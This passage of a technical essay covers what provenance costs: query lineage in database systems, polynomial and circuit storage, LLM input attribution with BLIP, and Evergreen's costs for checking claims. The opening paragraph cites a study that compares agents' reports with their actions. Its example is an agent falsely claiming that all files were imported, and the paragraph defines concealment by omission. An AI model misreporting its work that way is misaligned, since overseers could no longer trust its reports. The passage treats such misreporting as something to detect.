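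To catch an omission, reviewers need a record of what the model knew. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares what agents report with what they did. If an agent imports eight of ten files, "eight files were imported; two failed" is honest, and "all ten files were imported" is false. An omission counts as concealment only if the agent knew the omitted information, the information mattered, and its absence would leave the user with a false belief.

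The regulator could make a similar comparison if its database logged every query the model ran, including those whose results were left out of the answer. An official might then see that the model had looked up the fines for each region before writing about Bexley's pass. The log would help much less if the model had read all eight rows at once, since any short summary leaves out most of what the model has read.

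## What provenance costs

Any record that helps an official check an answer, including a log of the model's queries, takes computing time, storage and somebody's attention. The amount depends mostly on the design. Recording the provenance of an SQL query usually takes between a fraction of the time needed to run the query and a few times that time. When a model reads the rows itself, finding the rows behind one answer takes about as much computing as producing a second answer. Checking a summary can take a model call per row for each claim.

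### Recording a query's lineage

A database can record lineage while the query runs, rewrite the query so that it returns lineage with the result, or compute lineage only when someone asks for it.

*Smoke* (Psallidas and Wu, 2018) describes a database engine that records lineage as it runs queries. An engine already has to sort rows into groups to carry out a GROUP BY, so Smoke keeps the list of row numbers for each group. On four TPC-H queries over about 1 GB of data, recording lineage added at most 22% to the running time, and the slowest query took only about 0.3 seconds without it. Once the lineage was recorded, finding the rows behind a total in a table of 10 million rows usually took about a millisecond. The drawback is that somebody has to build the recording into the engine. If the engine instead reports each link between input and output rows to separate software, the function calls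 alone can double the running time of an operation.

Rewriting works with an existing database. Systems such as Perm and GProM turn the user's query into a longer one, with extra columns that identify the source rows. For the regulator's totals, the output would be:

| region | total_fine | Sites row | Inspections row |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | s1 | i1 |
| North | 1,000 | s1 | i2 |
| South | 500 | s3 | i4 |

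The North's total appears twice because two inspections contributed to it, and a total computed from a million rows would appear a million times. In one test, Psallidas and Wu ran a simple join of two tables. Rewriting the query and indexing its output added 140% to the running time, while Smoke added 41%.

ProvSQL also rewrites queries, but it avoids the copying by giving each result row a pointer to an expression stored elsewhere. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, report that queries take about two to three times as long with provenance as without, and that this ratio hardly changes as the database grows from 1 GB to 10 GB. One exception, a query that computed eight aggregates over the largest table, ran out of memory on a computer with 64 GB once the database exceeded 2 GB. For another query, the overhead disappeared at one database size because PostgreSQL happened to use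 a faster plan for the rewritten version. Only 6 of the 22 TPC-H queries run on ProvSQL unchanged, so the overhead for many complicated queries is unknown.

Working out the lineage only on demand doesn't slow the original query, but the person who asks for it has to wait. *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* (2024) describes a compromise called PredTrace, which saves some intermediate results during the original query. PredTrace then usually finds the lineage in much less time than the original query took, whereas GProM and a similar system, Trace, are orders of magnitude slower. If PredTrace saves no intermediate results, it may return extra rows as well as the correct ones.

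Few readers check sources, so it often makes sense to compute lineage only when somebody asks for it. ProvSQL records lineage during the query, which adds one or two times the normal running time to every query. If officials want the rows behind one answer in ten, recomputing them takes less time overall unless each recomputation takes more than about 10 to 20 times as long as the original query. Recording lineage during the query is better if software uses it to check every answer before it appears, for example to make sure that the user is allowed to see all the rows behind a total.

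The overhead of provenance matters little when a model queries a small database. Claude Opus 4.6 took 9.8 seconds on average to write one of Evergreen's queries, so nobody would notice a few extra hundredths of a second in the database. The overhead would matter much more if it doubled the computation for every query on a company's petabytes of data.

Storage is a smaller problem than it looks. At four bytes per row number, the lineage of a total over a million rows takes about 4 MB. If the rows are consecutive, the database can store only the first and last numbers. Ordinary compression helps with less regular lineage, and *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage* (2024) reports that GZip saved a lot of space with minimal effect on speed. A system that recomputes lineage on demand needs to store only the query, its date and the old versions of the rows, which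 the regulator has to keep anyway if it wants to reproduce published figures.

### Keeping polynomials small

How-provenance can take far more space than lineage because it lists every combination of rows that gives the result. Suppose the regulator asks which regions have a site that failed in each of the last ten years, and one site failed five times every year. Each product combines one failure from each year, so there are 5¹⁰ products, or nearly 10 million, for that site alone.

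Taking out common factors solves this. The same polynomial can be written with 51 variables, as the site's row times ten brackets that each add up one year's five failures. Databases can also store query results in factorised form, and *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026) cites work by Olteanu and Závodný on how large such forms have to be.

When a polynomial has no short factorised form that is easy to find, a circuit can help. This is a network of additions and multiplications in which several later steps can use the same intermediate result. Suppose the claim is that at least ten reviews mention a sewer smell, and 100 of them do. Evergreen's formula for "at least ten" adds up one product for every set of ten matching reviews, and there are about 17 trillion such sets.

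A circuit can go through the 100 reviews one at a time and keep ten expressions, for sets of one review, sets of two, and so on up to ten. With each new review, the expression for sets of three becomes its old value plus the product of the new review and the old expression for sets of two. Each expression takes one multiplication and one addition per review, so the whole circuit needs at most 2,000 operations. The circuit stays small because it stores each old expression once, even though two of the new ones use it.

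ProvSQL stores provenance as circuits, and Sen and colleagues say this is why it scales better than GProM. Evaluating a circuit for a given set of values is usually quick, because the software calculates each step only once. Calculating probabilities is harder, because different steps may depend on the same rows. The program ProvSQL uses for this ran out of memory on one query with eight joins.

Nobody can read a circuit, and writing out all the alternatives would produce the 17 trillion products again. An official can still use the circuit to answer a specific question, such as whether the claim holds without a certain review, or look at a single product, which is all that Evergreen shows.

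Neither form helps much with a total, because every fine that counts has to appear in the expression somewhere.

### When the model reads the rows

BLIP, the system that looks for a small part of the input from which the model gives the same answer, has to pay for its reruns. Lin and colleagues measured the cost relative to that of the original question. These are the results for their recommended strategy with gpt-4o-mini. The pruning phase discards whole blocks of text, and refinement then removes single sentences:

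| Source texts | Text left after pruning | Cost of pruning | Text left after refinement | Cost of both phases | Time for both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 10.6% | 0.35 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 s |
| Wikipedia, mostly simpler questions | 12.1% | 0.2 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 s |
| Wikipedia, mostly multi-step questions | 20.3% | 0.3 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 s |
| Contracts | not reported | not reported | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 s |
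| Medical research | not reported | not reported | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 s |

An answer with provenance costs 2.1 to 2.4 times as much as an answer alone. The obvious alternative is to start from the full text and try removing one sentence at a time. On the scientific papers, which average about 9,000 tokens, this cost over 100 times as much as asking the original question and took more than two hours.

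Most of BLIP's cost comes from refinement. Someone willing to accept a tenth or a fifth of the text as provenance could stop after pruning, which takes around two seconds and costs at most about a third as much as asking the original question.

These figures leave out ranking the blocks by relevance, which Lin and colleagues did in advance. The omission is small with the recommended method, because a system can prepare a numerical representation of each block before anyone asks a question. If a language model ranks the blocks instead, it needs the question and the answer first, so the table's figures would be too low for a new question.

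When the provenance is large, BLIP makes the model read much more text. Pruning starts with the most relevant of 20 blocks and adds one at a time, rereading the earlier blocks at each step. An answer that needs the top three therefore takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 block reads, less than a third of the text. An answer that needed all 20 would take 210, more than ten times the text. A binary search takes between 19 and about 67, so BLIP switches to it after about eight blocks. A poor ranking has the same effect as a large provenance, because the sentence that matters may be in the fifteenth block.

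Refinement has a similar weakness, since it has to test every sentence it keeps. For a total over 1,000 positive fines, BLIP would rerun the question about 1,000 times on almost the whole table, and would then return the whole table. Model providers charge less for a prompt whose beginning they have already processed (half price for gpt-4o-mini and a quarter for gemini-2-flash), but the search would still cost hundreds of times as much as the question. A database could record the same lineage for a fraction of the cost of one query.

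Looking for one provenance costs about 1.3 times as much as answering the original question. Looking for five raises this only to about 1.8 times, because BLIP can reuse earlier results.

### Checking a summary of 20 claims

Evergreen, which turns each claim in a summary into a query and has a model label the rows, can be far more expensive. Lee and colleagues give the mean cost of checking one claim on their 32-claim test, at list prices from the first half of 2026. The last column multiplies it by 20:

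| Method | One claim | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Evergreen with Claude Opus 4.6, every row | $15.88 | $317.60 |
| Evergreen with Claude Opus 4.6, optimised | $5.05 | $101.00 |
| Opus 4.6 writing its own checking program, with Sonnet 4.6 reading texts | $1.29 | $25.80 |
| Asking Opus 4.6 directly | $0.945 | $18.90 |
| Evergreen with Qwen3-VL, optimised | $0.183 | $3.66 |
| Evergreen with Qwen3-Next, optimised | $0.113 | $2.26 |

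The claims in this test each covered an average of about 2,100 rows, where a row is one review or conversation. The unoptimised version therefore costs less than a cent per row, and the expense comes from the number of rows. Early stopping, sampling and the other shortcuts cut the cost by a factor of 3.1 with no loss of accuracy.

Changing the model saves much more. With Qwen3-VL, Evergreen's cost fell by a factor of almost 28, while its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.87, still above the 0.83 of the best method from outside Evergreen. A regulator could reasonably check every claim with the cheap model and use Opus only for the claims that matter most or that the cheap model rejects.

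These savings are limited because Opus still writes the queries, at about $0.051 each, which is nearly half the cost of checking a claim with Qwen3-Next. An earlier version of the test reported only $0.021 per claim with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but that figure apparently left out the cost of writing the query.

Asking Opus directly would cost less than the $18.90 in the table if one prompt contained all 20 claims. Input accounts for nearly all of the cost, since filling a 200,000-token prompt costs $1. But the model would still miss any review that did not fit in the prompt.

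Evergreen can also save each response from the model and reuse it when another claim leads to exactly the same prompt. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, this halved the cost of checking eight claims. With the same saving, checking the 20 claims with Opus would cost about $50 instead of $101. The saving for a real summary depends on how much its claims overlap. "This branch ranks first for service" and "that branch ranks second for service" need the same labels, so the second check is almost free. Checks of a claim about service and a claim about vegan options can't reuse each other's responses, even if the claims concern the same reviews. Lee and colleagues leave planning the checks of a whole summary together to future work. This might let a model answer several questions about a review in one call.

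A person could do the work instead. At ten seconds a row, reading 2,100 rows once takes almost six hours, or about $175 at $30 an hour. That is not much more than Evergreen's $101, and a careful reader might notice things that none of the 20 claims mentions. But the reader would have to keep 20 separate counts in their head the whole time, which may not be possible.

### A million rows to read

Reading the lineage is often the largest burden. The lineage of a total over a million rows has at least a million rows, and at ten seconds each, an official would need about 2,800 hours to read them, well over a year of full-time work. Even a complete and correct lineage can be useless in that form.

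There are several ways to shorten it. The table uses the South's wrong total of 800, from the query without a condition on the year:

| What the official gets | For the South's 800 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group | 500 from 2025 and 300 from 2024 | errors within a group |
| The range of values in each column | years 2024 to 2025, fines 300 to 500 | which rows are unusual, and how many |
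| The largest contributions | i4, with a fine of 500 | small amounts, including i5 |
| A random sample | i4 or i5 | rare errors |
| The query's conditions in words | all failed inspections in the South | false entries in the rows |

Ranges are probably the best choice for an official who has only a few seconds to check an answer. They are as short for a million rows as for two, and they show that the condition on the year is missing just as the full lineage would. They work badly when the wrong rows have normal-looking values in every column.

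A random sample of 300 rows has about a 95% chance of including an error if 1% of the million rows are wrong. If only 100 rows are wrong, the chance is about 3%, although one of those errors might be a fine of 400 entered as 4 million. Sorting by amount would catch that error immediately, but not a fine of 4 million entered as 400.

Grouping gives the official the most choice, since they can start with totals by year and then open one of them. Psallidas and Wu observe that people seldom want the whole list when it is long, and usually filter it or add it up with further queries. Smoke can prepare for these queries if the filters are known in advance. In one test, preparing for two filters kept every response below 150 milliseconds, but raised the overhead of recording the lineage from 22% of the original query to 165%. The extra work is worthwhile for a dashboard that hundreds of people use,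 but not for a question that someone asks once.

For text, Lin and colleagues estimate reading effort as the share of a document that someone has to read. If the suggested passages do not reproduce the model's answer, they assume that the person reads the passages and then the entire document. By this measure, a person using BLIP has to read 3% to 12% of the text, compared with 26% to 36% when gpt-4o names its own sources. They calculated these figures without timing any readers, and they counted a passage as a success even if the answer it reproduced was wrong. At BLIP's rates, a journalist would read between one and four pages of a 35-page police file. For the whole collection of 1.5 million pages, the journalists would still have to read 45,000 to 180,000 pages to check the answer to a single question.
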